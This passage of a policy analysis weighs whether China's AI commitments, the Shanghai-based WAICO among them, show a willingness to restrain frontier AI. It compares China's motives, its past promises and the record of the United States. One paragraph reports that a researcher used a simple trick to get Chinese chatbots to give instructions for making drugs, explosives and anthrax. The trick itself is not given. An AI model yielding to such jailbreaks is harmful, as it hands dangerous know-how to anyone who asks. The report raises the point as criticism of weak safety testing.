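Twenty-nine countries signed. RIA Novosti's *Россия и КНР создали организацию по сотрудничеству в области ИИ* (2026) lists Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Brazil, South Africa and Malaysia among them. Twelve of the founders are Asian, counting China, and ten are African. Eight more countries signed at the end of July, including Iran, Vietnam and Tanzania, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November, the Chinese foreign ministry counted 38 founding members.

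WAICO's 29 founders and eight later signatories do not include the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, India or any member of the European Union. Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026) counts official representatives from 102 countries and international organisations at the conference, so many governments seem to have attended without joining. China appears to be the only member whose companies compete near the frontier, so for now WAICO could not coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers even if every member wanted one.

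### Its charter and powers

The treaty creates an independent intergovernmental body headquartered in Shanghai. It is meant to promote international cooperation and steer AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction", according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). Kazakhstan's government gave its citizens a more detailed summary of the draft, which is reproduced in Mail.ru's *Казахстан стал учредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества по искусственному интеллекту*. According to that summary, the organisation would narrow the technology gap between countries and develop common approaches to governance, standards and safe development, for civilian purposes only. That limit would exclude the military questions on which Beijing has been most reluctant to accept detailed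 rules.

The RCC, a body of post-Soviet communications authorities to which six of WAICO's founders belong, gave the plainest account of what the organisation would do. Its *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists WAICO's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source AI. Safe and trustworthy AI is among the objectives, but none of the three main functions is a safety function. These accounts don't mention a budget, voting rules, or any power to test a model or penalise a member.

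WAICO's first reported meeting suggests that its safety side was still undeveloped. Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* reports that Iran proposed a department for AI ethics at a summit in Beijing in November 2026, so WAICO probably didn't have one already. An Iranian diplomat also urged members to counter the military use of AI, which seems to fall outside a civilian mandate. The account comes only from Iranian media, but it suggests that members may raise subjects that Beijing did not choose.

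The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, approved the treaty establishing the organisation on 6 November, as reported in Beijing Daily's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026). Three days later, a foreign ministry spokesman said that China was the first to ratify it and that this showed its sincerity and firm commitment, as reported in Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026). He promised practical cooperation and capacity-building for the Global South but did not mention *anquan* (safety or security).

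Russia accepted the treaty by government decree later that month. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* gives 26 November as the effective date of both the treaty and the decree. The date may apply only to the decree, so the treaty may not have been in force by early December.

### Five questions for the plan and the organisation

| Question | Action Plan | WAICO |
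|---|---|---|
| What did it cost? | Almost nothing | A treaty, a headquarters and Xi's personal backing |
| Who could punish a breach? | Nobody, since it contains no duties | Members could leave or complain, but many want Chinese technology |
| Would an unwilling state have done the same? | Almost certainly | Yes, if it wanted to lead |
| Can outsiders see compliance? | For training and joint laboratories, but hardly for risk assessment | For meetings and projects, but not yet for safety |
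| What did China leave out? | Thresholds and named frontier risks | Any known power to test models |

China wrote the Action Plan and founded the Shanghai organisation, so it had little in either to decline. For both, the last question is therefore about what they leave out.

WAICO is clearly the more expensive commitment, but the expense is evidence against an intent to race only if a government bent on racing would refuse to pay it. A China that wanted to build the most powerful AI as fast as possible could pay for an office in Shanghai, train foreign officials and negotiate standards without delaying any of its models. It might even benefit, since customers and allies are useful in a race.

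The same act can be strong evidence of one intention and almost no evidence of another. As an illustration, suppose there is a 60 percent chance that a government would found a body like the Shanghai organisation if it wanted to lead global AI governance, and a 10 percent chance if it did not. An observer who started out 50 percent sure that China wants to lead would become about 86 percent sure after the founding. Now suppose the chance is 50 percent if China is willing to restrain its own AI development, and 45 percent if it is not. The observer's confidence that China is willing would rise only from 50 to about 53 percent.

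### Four possible motives

Beijing may have founded WAICO because it worries about AI risk, or because it wants to gain influence among developing countries, create markets for Chinese models and standards, or look responsible next to Washington. It could easily have all four motives, but when they conflict, each would lead it to act differently.

| Motive | What China would do if this motive came first | Evidence by early December 2026 |
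|---|---|---|
| Concern about risk | Give WAICO a testing unit and let it examine Chinese models | No public sign of either |
| Influence | Recruit widely and offer training and aid, even where sales are unlikely | Strong: most members are developing countries |
| Markets | Tie help to Chinese models, and promote standards that Chinese products already meet | Standards and open source are main functions, but the projects are too new to judge |
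| Contrast with Washington | Do more when the United States withdraws and less when it engages | Mixed: the policy began under Biden |

Beijing openly acknowledges a version of the influence motive. CGTN (2026), the state broadcaster, called the organisation a response to the Global South's wish to close the digital divide. Colville of the China Media Project is less charitable, writing that China's 2017 AI plan put international status ahead of security and economic growth among the technology's benefits, and that Xi told the Politburo in 2018 that AI could have a "lead goose effect", after the bird that sets the flock's course. Before WAICO existed, Colville predicted that it would follow the template of China's AI cooperation schemes with the BRICS group of emerging economies and other blocs, and pursue the same aims.

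The membership and the choice of Shanghai both fit his prediction. In 2023 the Initiative had supported discussing an international AI institution within the UN. A body outside the UN, in a Chinese city, gives Beijing more say over staff and agenda. But developing countries such as Laos have their own good reasons to want access to AI, and the organisation can be useful to them even if it also serves China's influence. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of the Initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

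The market motive would work more slowly. If officials in Lusaka learn to use AI on Chinese models, and Zambia adopts standards that Chinese products already meet, the next government contract is more likely to go to a Chinese supplier. According to an official expert commentary quoted by Colville, Safety Governance Framework 2.0 would "gain international trust" and so help Chinese AI expand abroad. On this reading, safety rules are partly meant to help sell Chinese AI. A seller who needs trust still has a reason to avoid accidents, but would favour safety features that buyers notice over tests for rare catastrophes.

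The Initiative's original motive can't have been to contrast China with Washington, because Xi announced it in 2023, when Biden was president and about to send a delegation to Bletchley. American policy has since made that contrast far more useful to China. *APEC Gagal Dukung Sistem Perdagangan Berbasis Aturan WTO untuk Tahun Kedua* (2026) reports that at the Shenzhen summit in November 2026, Trump opposed global AI rules while Xi presented AI as an engine of growth. A few days earlier, China's ambassador in Washington had invited the United States to join WAICO. UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit* relays a report that observers regard the body as a competitor to Pax Silica, an American scheme to protect AI and chip supply chains from China. The invitation is weak evidence of openness, because Trump was unlikely to accept it.

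Of the possible motives for founding WAICO, concern about risk has the least support in what the organisation has done so far. An article in *Nature* did argue in late 2025 that China was leading the world in AI governance and that other governments should join WAICO. Colville replied by testing Chinese chatbots. He used a simple trick to get instructions for making drugs, explosives and anthrax from DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, and asked how a country so devoted to regulation could neglect such a basic failure. The failure probably persists because China's binding rules do not require companies to test for it. A government that had founded WAICO mainly out of concern about catastrophe would have had an obvious reason to close that gap first.

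WAICO's support for open-source AI could also make restraint harder. Xi promised in November 2025 that China would deepen open-source cooperation with the world, and Colville concludes that a reversal is now impossible. Z.AI's staged release of GLM-5.3 the following August suggests he overstates this, since a company can delay publishing a model without abandoning openness. Still, if Beijing ever decided that a model was too dangerous to publish, it would be withholding something it had promised WAICO's members.

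### Can a wish for status bind China?

A government that wants admiration for its rules has a reason to keep them. China now hosts WAICO, which has 37 other members, and has told them that its commitment is firm. If a Chinese model caused a disaster in one of their countries after Beijing had ignored a standard that WAICO adopted, Beijing would be much more embarrassed than if it had never claimed to lead. This is a form of tying hands, and it doesn't depend on whether Chinese leaders worry about AI risk.

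The argument holds only if the loss of status would outweigh the gain from cheating and others could detect the cheating. Suppose that breaking a safety rule would gain Beijing 10 and that exposure would mean a loss of status worth 50. Beijing would keep the rule only if it thought the chance of exposure was above 20 percent. For a model that a company trains and uses internally, the chance might be 5 percent. For an open-weight model, it could be close to 100 percent, because anyone can download the model and repeat its safety tests. WAICO, which was set up partly to promote open models, might therefore bind China most effectively on those models.

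Members would also have to be willing to complain. Many of them want Chinese computing power and training, and few have institutes that could test a frontier model themselves. They are more likely to notice and object if the promised laboratories are never built than if China has a safety lapse. China's reputation in WAICO currently depends mostly on how generously it shares AI, and would depend on restraint only if members adopted a safety standard that a Chinese company could fail.

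## The commitments taken together: motives, past pledges and equal standards

Each of the four commitments is weak evidence of restraint on its own, so people who trust Beijing's intentions usually point to the whole set. Their critics reply that four easy promises are little better as evidence than one if the same diplomatic motive produced them all.

### The two readings

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke make the best-known case for the set in The Wire China. They don't number their premises, but their argument seems to run like this:

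1. Since 2023 Chinese authorities have acted on AI risk abroad, through CnAISDA and the Action Plan, and at home, through work on an AI law and the 2024 reform resolution.
2. These steps came from different parts of the Chinese system and point in the same direction.
3. A government indifferent to safety would not have produced this pattern.
4. Beijing is therefore probably not indifferent, and there is more room for cooperation than the race narrative allows.

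The argument that these commitments show China's intent depends on an unstated premise, that China made them out of concern about AI's risks. This is most plausible for the domestic steps, because a law for Chinese companies does little to win approval abroad. But Beijing also regulates AI to control political content, so it would have made some of the same rules even if it did not care about frontier risks.

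Even if the conclusion is right, the restraint claim could still be true. A government can worry about AI accidents, regulate heavily and still refuse to slow its best laboratories. In the Trivium China Podcast episode *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium takes roughly this view of Beijing. She thinks China takes AI risk seriously but will not accept that its own progress is the problem.

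Alex Colville gives the best version of the sceptical reading in China Media Project, although he wrote mainly about WAICO and not about all four commitments. Applied to the set, his argument is:

1. The commitments give nobody the power to make China do anything it does not want to do.
2. Beijing has motives for making them that do not depend on AI risk, chiefly international standing and markets for Chinese AI.
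3. When safety conflicts with national strategy, strategy wins.
4. A government with no intention of restraining itself would therefore have made the same commitments, and foreigners should "expect China first, not safety first".

Colville supports the third premise with examples from outside frontier AI. Provincial governments flouted environmental rules during the boom of the 1990s and 2000s, and ignored basic safety rules while enforcing the zero-Covid policy. In late 2025 a test car ran over two pedestrians in Hunan. It belonged to Hello Auto, a company about six months old that planned to have 70,000 self-driving vehicles on the road by 2027. One of the company's founders had called safety a priority that September.

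The car accident proves little, since an American company's test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The provincial record is more troubling. It suggests that local officials have stronger reasons to deliver growth than to carry out Beijing's promises, so even a sincere promise could fail. This casts doubt more on China's ability to keep promises than on its intent.

### One policy or four decisions

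The second premise of each reading is partly a claim about whether the commitments were made independently. Together, they are much stronger evidence of China's intent if they came from four separate decisions, each of which required China to give something up, than if they came from a single policy of looking responsible.

Chinese authorities have used very similar wording for three different audiences, which suggests a single policy. In April 2025 the official readout of the Politburo's AI session called for better laws and regulations, policies, application norms and ethical guidelines. The Party used the same list that October in its recommendations for the next five-year plan. When reporters asked about AI risk in September 2026, the foreign ministry's spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, repeated it almost word for word, according to Xinhua's Chinese text of his answer.

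Bletchley and the Action Plan are also closely related, because China's delegate at Bletchley promoted the same 2023 initiative that the plan later expanded. CnAISDA is a partial exception because Chinese experts had pressed for an institute and competed to run it. But the government gave it the diplomatic role that the policy called for.

The Lima sentence on nuclear weapons fits the policy less well. The United States proposed it, negotiating it took more than a year, and agreeing to it risked annoying Russia. A government that only wanted to look responsible could have agreed to it at Woodside a year earlier.

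The four commitments therefore look more like two pieces of evidence. One is a general policy of taking part in AI governance, and the other is a separate decision about nuclear launch, which has little bearing on whether China would limit its AI companies. Together, the four commitments are only slightly stronger evidence against the restraint claim than the best one alone.

A later decision shows more independence. China has long wanted the United Nations to lead on AI governance, but in September 2026 it agreed to a bilateral dialogue and an incident channel with Washington. *AI合作机制偏美方思路？*, in Singapore's Lianhe Zaobao, reports that a journalist asked Guo whether this was closer to the American approach than to China's own. Guo didn't answer directly, but repeated that the UN should be the main channel and added that China was also willing to talk to Washington. Beijing had accepted a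 format it did not prefer, which made its position slightly less consistent.

### What Beijing might gain from safety talk

China may also promote AI safety for tactical reasons because it trails the United States in AI. Beijing may hope to gain ground if the United States slows down, or that goodwill might persuade Washington to relax its controls on chip exports.

A slowdown by American companies might help China less than one would expect. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts the best Chinese models six to seven months behind the American ones, and estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if Chinese companies could not learn from American progress. Chinese companies train on the output of American models (distillation) and copy methods that have already worked. They can also buy training data for less a few months after American companies have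 paid full price. If American companies held back each new model for another six months, Chinese companies would have nothing new to learn from during that time, and the gap might hardly change.

Limits on computing power would reduce the American lead more. But American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones, so they would still have eight times as much if they gave up half. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States would probably stay ahead. The estimate depends on scarce evidence about distillation, and Beijing may disagree with it. If Chinese leaders believe an American pause would let them catch up, they have a reason to encourage one even if they are wrong.

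Easier access to chips would be a more certain gain. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* describes China's AI industry as inventive but short of chips and money, with its six leading companies together earning about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. Fudan University describes American chip policy in 2026 as "selective, conditional approval" and not a complete ban, so Beijing has something to bargain for.

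In a speech in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi called for a global effort to govern AI and objected to the "overstretching" of national security (Ng and Chan, 2026, *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI*). But Beijing did not make safety talks conditional on concessions from Washington. It agreed to the September dialogue while the chip controls were in force, and it asked for cooperation at Shenzhen just after Washington had tightened them. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the chip dispute was still unresolved after that meeting.

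This record does not rule out a tactical motive, because a patient negotiator might have done the same. Even proof of a tactical motive would not show that China's concern was insincere, since a country can fear an AI accident and also want better chips. A tactical motive mainly weakens the commitments as evidence, because it gives China another reason to make them even if it does not intend to keep them.

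### Beijing's answer to the calls for a slowdown

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for companies to slow frontier AI development, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk soon agreed. If Beijing only wanted its rivals to slow down, it should have welcomed the idea, but many reports said that China had rejected it.

The foreign ministry's own words are less clear. According to Xinhua's Chinese report, a journalist asked Guo on 14 September about the calls to slow down and about Amodei's statement that a Chinese lead in AI would endanger American national security. Guo replied that spreading "threat narratives" and engaging in confrontation and vicious competition would disrupt global AI governance and serve nobody's interest. He did not mention slowing down. The Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026), an Associated Press report,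 translates his phrase as "fearmongering". In *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026), SCSP, an American policy organisation that focuses on competition in technology, takes the ministry to have dismissed the idea of a slowdown with that word. But Guo's answer makes at least as much sense as a reply to Amodei's statement.

The next day, reporters asked him to explain further and to say how China judged the risk of people using AI to make biological weapons. He again neither accepted nor refused a slowdown. He said that faster progress made it more urgent to strengthen safeguards "to prevent it from getting out of control", according to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026). He pointed to version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, which the authorities had released the day before, and said that no country or company could find effective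 solutions alone.

Others were blunter. The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026) quotes Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research group Omdia, saying China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies. The state newspaper Global Times called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook". *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), in the same newspaper, cites Chinese experts who thought both sides of the American debate wanted to contain China.

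The terms of the proposal explain much of this hostility. Amodei wanted democracies to widen their lead over China first, and then to slow down only as far as that lead allowed. Lianhe Zaobao's *中国回应AI“放缓论”倡多边主义* reports that he wanted to ban sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and to stop Chinese companies from smuggling chips, renting computing power abroad and distilling American models. He expected these measures to widen the American lead significantly within three to five years. A Chinese government that wanted a slowdown would still have had reason to dislike these terms.

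The episode is still slight evidence that Beijing would not limit its own AI development for safety's sake, as the restraint claim holds. On 13 September, a day before Guo spoke, Trump had dismissed the calls to slow down. Beijing could have offered to slow down if the United States did the same, with little risk that Washington would accept, and it would have looked more responsible than the White House. It made no such offer. Perhaps it feared being held to the offer later or, in Schaefer's explanation, did not want to concede that Chinese progress was dangerous. Its failure to offer is stronger evidence against the simple tactical hypothesis, because a government trying to slow its rivals would have encouraged Amodei and ignored his other proposals.

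According to SCSP, Trump wrote before his September meeting with Xi that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too. Neither government agreed to slow down at that meeting. Trump's statement is weak evidence of China's position, especially because the position he described matched his own.

In December, senior Chinese experts openly rejected a general slowdown in AI development at a forum in Hong Kong. The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* quotes Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI, as saying "Development is paramount". Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, said that evidence and market forces should set the pace, and urged mandatory reporting of incidents. The headline calls them "Chinese leaders", but neither man speaks for the government.

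Gao did say that restrictions should target AI that could exceed its design limits or rewrite its own goals. If Beijing enforced such a rule, it would be holding back a capability because it was dangerous, and the restraint claim would be false. The foreign ministry's words are compatible with such a rule but don't commit Beijing to it.

### What the government's plans put first

The government's economic plans were written mainly for Chinese officials, so they are a better guide to its priorities than diplomatic texts. The State Council's AI+ Initiative of August 2025 covers science, industry, consumption, welfare, public administration and international cooperation. According to China Media Project's summary, it aims to spread AI through 70 percent of society and the economy by 2027. The target refers to AI devices and agents and rises to 90 percent by 2030. Safety appears in the document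 as a supporting condition, with warnings about opaque models, invented answers and biased algorithms.

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke note that the government put even more emphasis on AI adoption after Chinese companies released models close to the Western frontier in 2024. A leadership determined to reach AGI first might have used that success to justify concentrating the country's chips in one project.

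The 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, has similar priorities. In its recommendations for the plan, the Party asked officials to seize the "commanding heights" in industrial uses of AI and to improve AI governance. It reserved "extraordinary measures" for bottlenecks such as chips and basic software. Beijing therefore treated its dependence on foreign suppliers as the most urgent problem. The plan does not make AGI the goal, but chips would also help in a race to AGI, so it does not rule one out.

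These priorities both support and weaken the restraint claim. A country that expects most of its gains from using AI in factories and hospitals would lose less by limiting the most advanced models than one counting entirely on AGI, so Beijing might accept such limits more readily. But officials with a 70 percent target have little reason to delay products, and the provincial record suggests they may put targets ahead of safety when the two conflict. The plans therefore make limits on frontier research more plausible than limits on deployment.

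### Four earlier promises

The good-faith claim depends partly on China's past behaviour. Xi made two relevant promises on 25 September 2015, when he visited President Barack Obama at the White House.

In the first, the two governments agreed not to conduct or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets by hacking for the benefit of their companies. The American security company FireEye reported in 2016 that break-ins by groups based in China had fallen sharply, but the decline had begun in mid-2014, over a year before the agreement. FireEye listed Chinese military reforms and American pressure, including criminal charges against five Chinese officers, among the likely causes. In late 2018 a senior official at the US National Security Agency said that China had gone well beyond the agreement's limits, and American prosecutors charged two men with a hacking campaign linked to China's Ministry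 of State Security. Beijing denied it. The agreement banned only theft meant to benefit companies, a purpose that is hard to prove, and did not cover spying for national security.

The other promise was Xi's spoken remark in 2015 that China did not intend to "pursue militarization" of the Spratly Islands, a disputed group in the South China Sea where it was building artificial islands. Satellite images published in December 2016 appeared to show anti-aircraft guns on all seven of its outposts, and in 2022 the American commander in the region said China had fully militarised at least three. Beijing says it has a right to defend its own territory and that American naval patrols are the real militarisation. Xi's defenders can also argue that he stated an intention and signed nothing, though most listeners at the time would have expected China to act differently.

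China has a better record on nuclear tests. It announced a moratorium after its 45th test in July 1996 and signed the test-ban treaty that September, though neither China nor the United States has ratified it. In February 2026 American officials accused China of conducting a small secret test in June 2020. China denied this, and the organisation that runs the treaty's monitoring network said it had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test at that time. A very small explosion could escape detection, so the dispute is unlikely to end soon.

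China joined the Montreal Protocol, which phases out ozone-damaging chemicals, in 1991, after richer countries had agreed to help developing ones pay for substitutes. It ended most production of CFCs, the main group of these chemicals, in 2007, more than two years before its deadline. Scientists later noticed that emissions of one CFC, CFC-11, were rising again. In 2019 they traced roughly 40 to 60 percent of the global increase to eastern China, using air samples from South Korea and Japan. Beijing disputed the scale of the problem but cracked down on illegal producers, and emissions soon fell.

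| Promise | Could outsiders check it? | What did China give up? | Did anyone powerful in China want it kept? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial cyber theft | Partly, from traces that China could deny | Stolen technology | Few, once American pressure eased | Hacking fell, then resumed, according to Washington |
| Spratly Islands | Yes, by satellite | A strong military position | Probably not the armed forces | Broken on the ordinary meaning of the words |
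| Nuclear tests | Mostly, by seismic monitoring | Some weapons development, after a final series of tests | Yes, if it kept rivals from testing too | Apparently kept, with one disputed allegation |
| Montreal Protocol | Yes, by sampling the air | Little, since others shared the expense | Yes, including makers of substitutes | Mostly kept, after a serious breach by private producers |

Four famous cases are not a fair sample, so two kept promises out of four do not establish a base rate of 50 percent, and an analyst could change that figure by adding two more cases. The differences between the cases are more useful. China kept the promises that did not conflict strongly with the interests of powerful groups at home. Verification alone did not decide the outcome, because everyone could see what China was building in the Spratlys and nobody stopped it. Monitoring helped most in the ozone case,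 where the central government had its own reasons to punish the companies that cheated.

The Bletchley Declaration and the Action Plan are unlike these promises because they contain so little that China could break. CnAISDA is an organisation, so China could let it decline without breaking its word. Xi has good reason to keep to the Lima sentence, as with the test moratorium, but outsiders cannot monitor launch software the way they monitor underground explosions.

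A future limit on frontier AI would be more like the cyber agreement, because the activity would be easy to hide, the gains from cheating could be large, and the parties could argue for years about what a laboratory had intended. Tests on open-weight models are closer to the ozone case, because anyone can examine the models without China's permission.

The incident channel has a more discouraging precedent. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call with China's defence minister, and Beijing declined. Schaefer thinks a major AI accident could change Beijing's policy on open models, but that Beijing would probably shut out foreigners, as it did over Covid-19, instead of telling them what had happened.

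### The same tests for the United States

The United States does no better on several of these tests. It did not sign the Paris declaration in 2025, and it voted against resolution 80/23 on AI in nuclear command, on which China abstained. According to Interfax-Ukraine, Trump said in Shenzhen in November 2026 that AI had some bad elements needing careful handling, but that he would not allow any global regulation that might restrain it.

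On 29 September 2026 Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The Associated Press reported that it is voluntary and has no legal force. A government and an industry determined to race could have signed it, so it is weak evidence of intent, as is China's signature at Bletchley. The accord might be better evidence if the auditors could publish their findings.

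The two countries' domestic rules also differ. China makes companies test public chatbots, mostly for forbidden content, while the White House accord relies on companies to police themselves. American companies have published more about frontier risks. The Free Press Journal also reports that Amodei and Altman say they slowed internal development in 2026, which Altman said put his company at a real competitive disadvantage. If so, these are among the largest sacrifices anyone in the field has made for restraint, but the evidence comes from the companies themselves and doesn't show anything about the American government.

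The test of past promises also raises doubts about the United States. It left the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018, while international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying. It withdrew openly rather than cheating in secret, but that might do little to reassure a Chinese official deciding whether to trust an American promise on AI.

If weak commitments prove that a country intends to race, they prove it of both China and the United States. The direct evidence is stronger for the United States, whose president said in September that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to the Los Angeles Times. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wants AI companies held accountable but also says that America must stay ahead of China, as Qi reports. Both countries may still be racing, but showing that China is the more reckless of the two requires better evidence than weak pledges.

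Beijing's promises are not stronger evidence just because the United States has behaved no better, because American hypocrisy doesn't change how likely an unwilling China was to sign. American refusals may even make some Chinese statements less informative, since Xi can safely call for global rules that Trump has promised to block. But those refusals also weaken the case against China, because a government that was willing to slow down might sensibly refuse to do so alone, an excuse also available to Washington.

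Each side can also set a condition that the other will never meet. Many Americans say they would feel safer slowing down once the US lead was larger. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the British institute GovAI, asked people in Washington how large it had to be, and nobody had a clear answer. She warns in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that "get ahead first" could become a permanent argument against regulation. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), Salib and Simon Goldstein argue that Beijing will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that Washington should be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual deal.

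The test moratorium is a partial counterexample. By 1996 the United States had conducted more than a thousand nuclear tests to China's 45, and China accepted a halt that made the gap in experience permanent. But China had already finished the tests it most wanted, and its existing weapons were enough to deter an attack. An AI agreement might likewise need to leave Beijing with a level of capability it considered sufficient, even though the Americans had more. Neither government has said publicly what that level would be.
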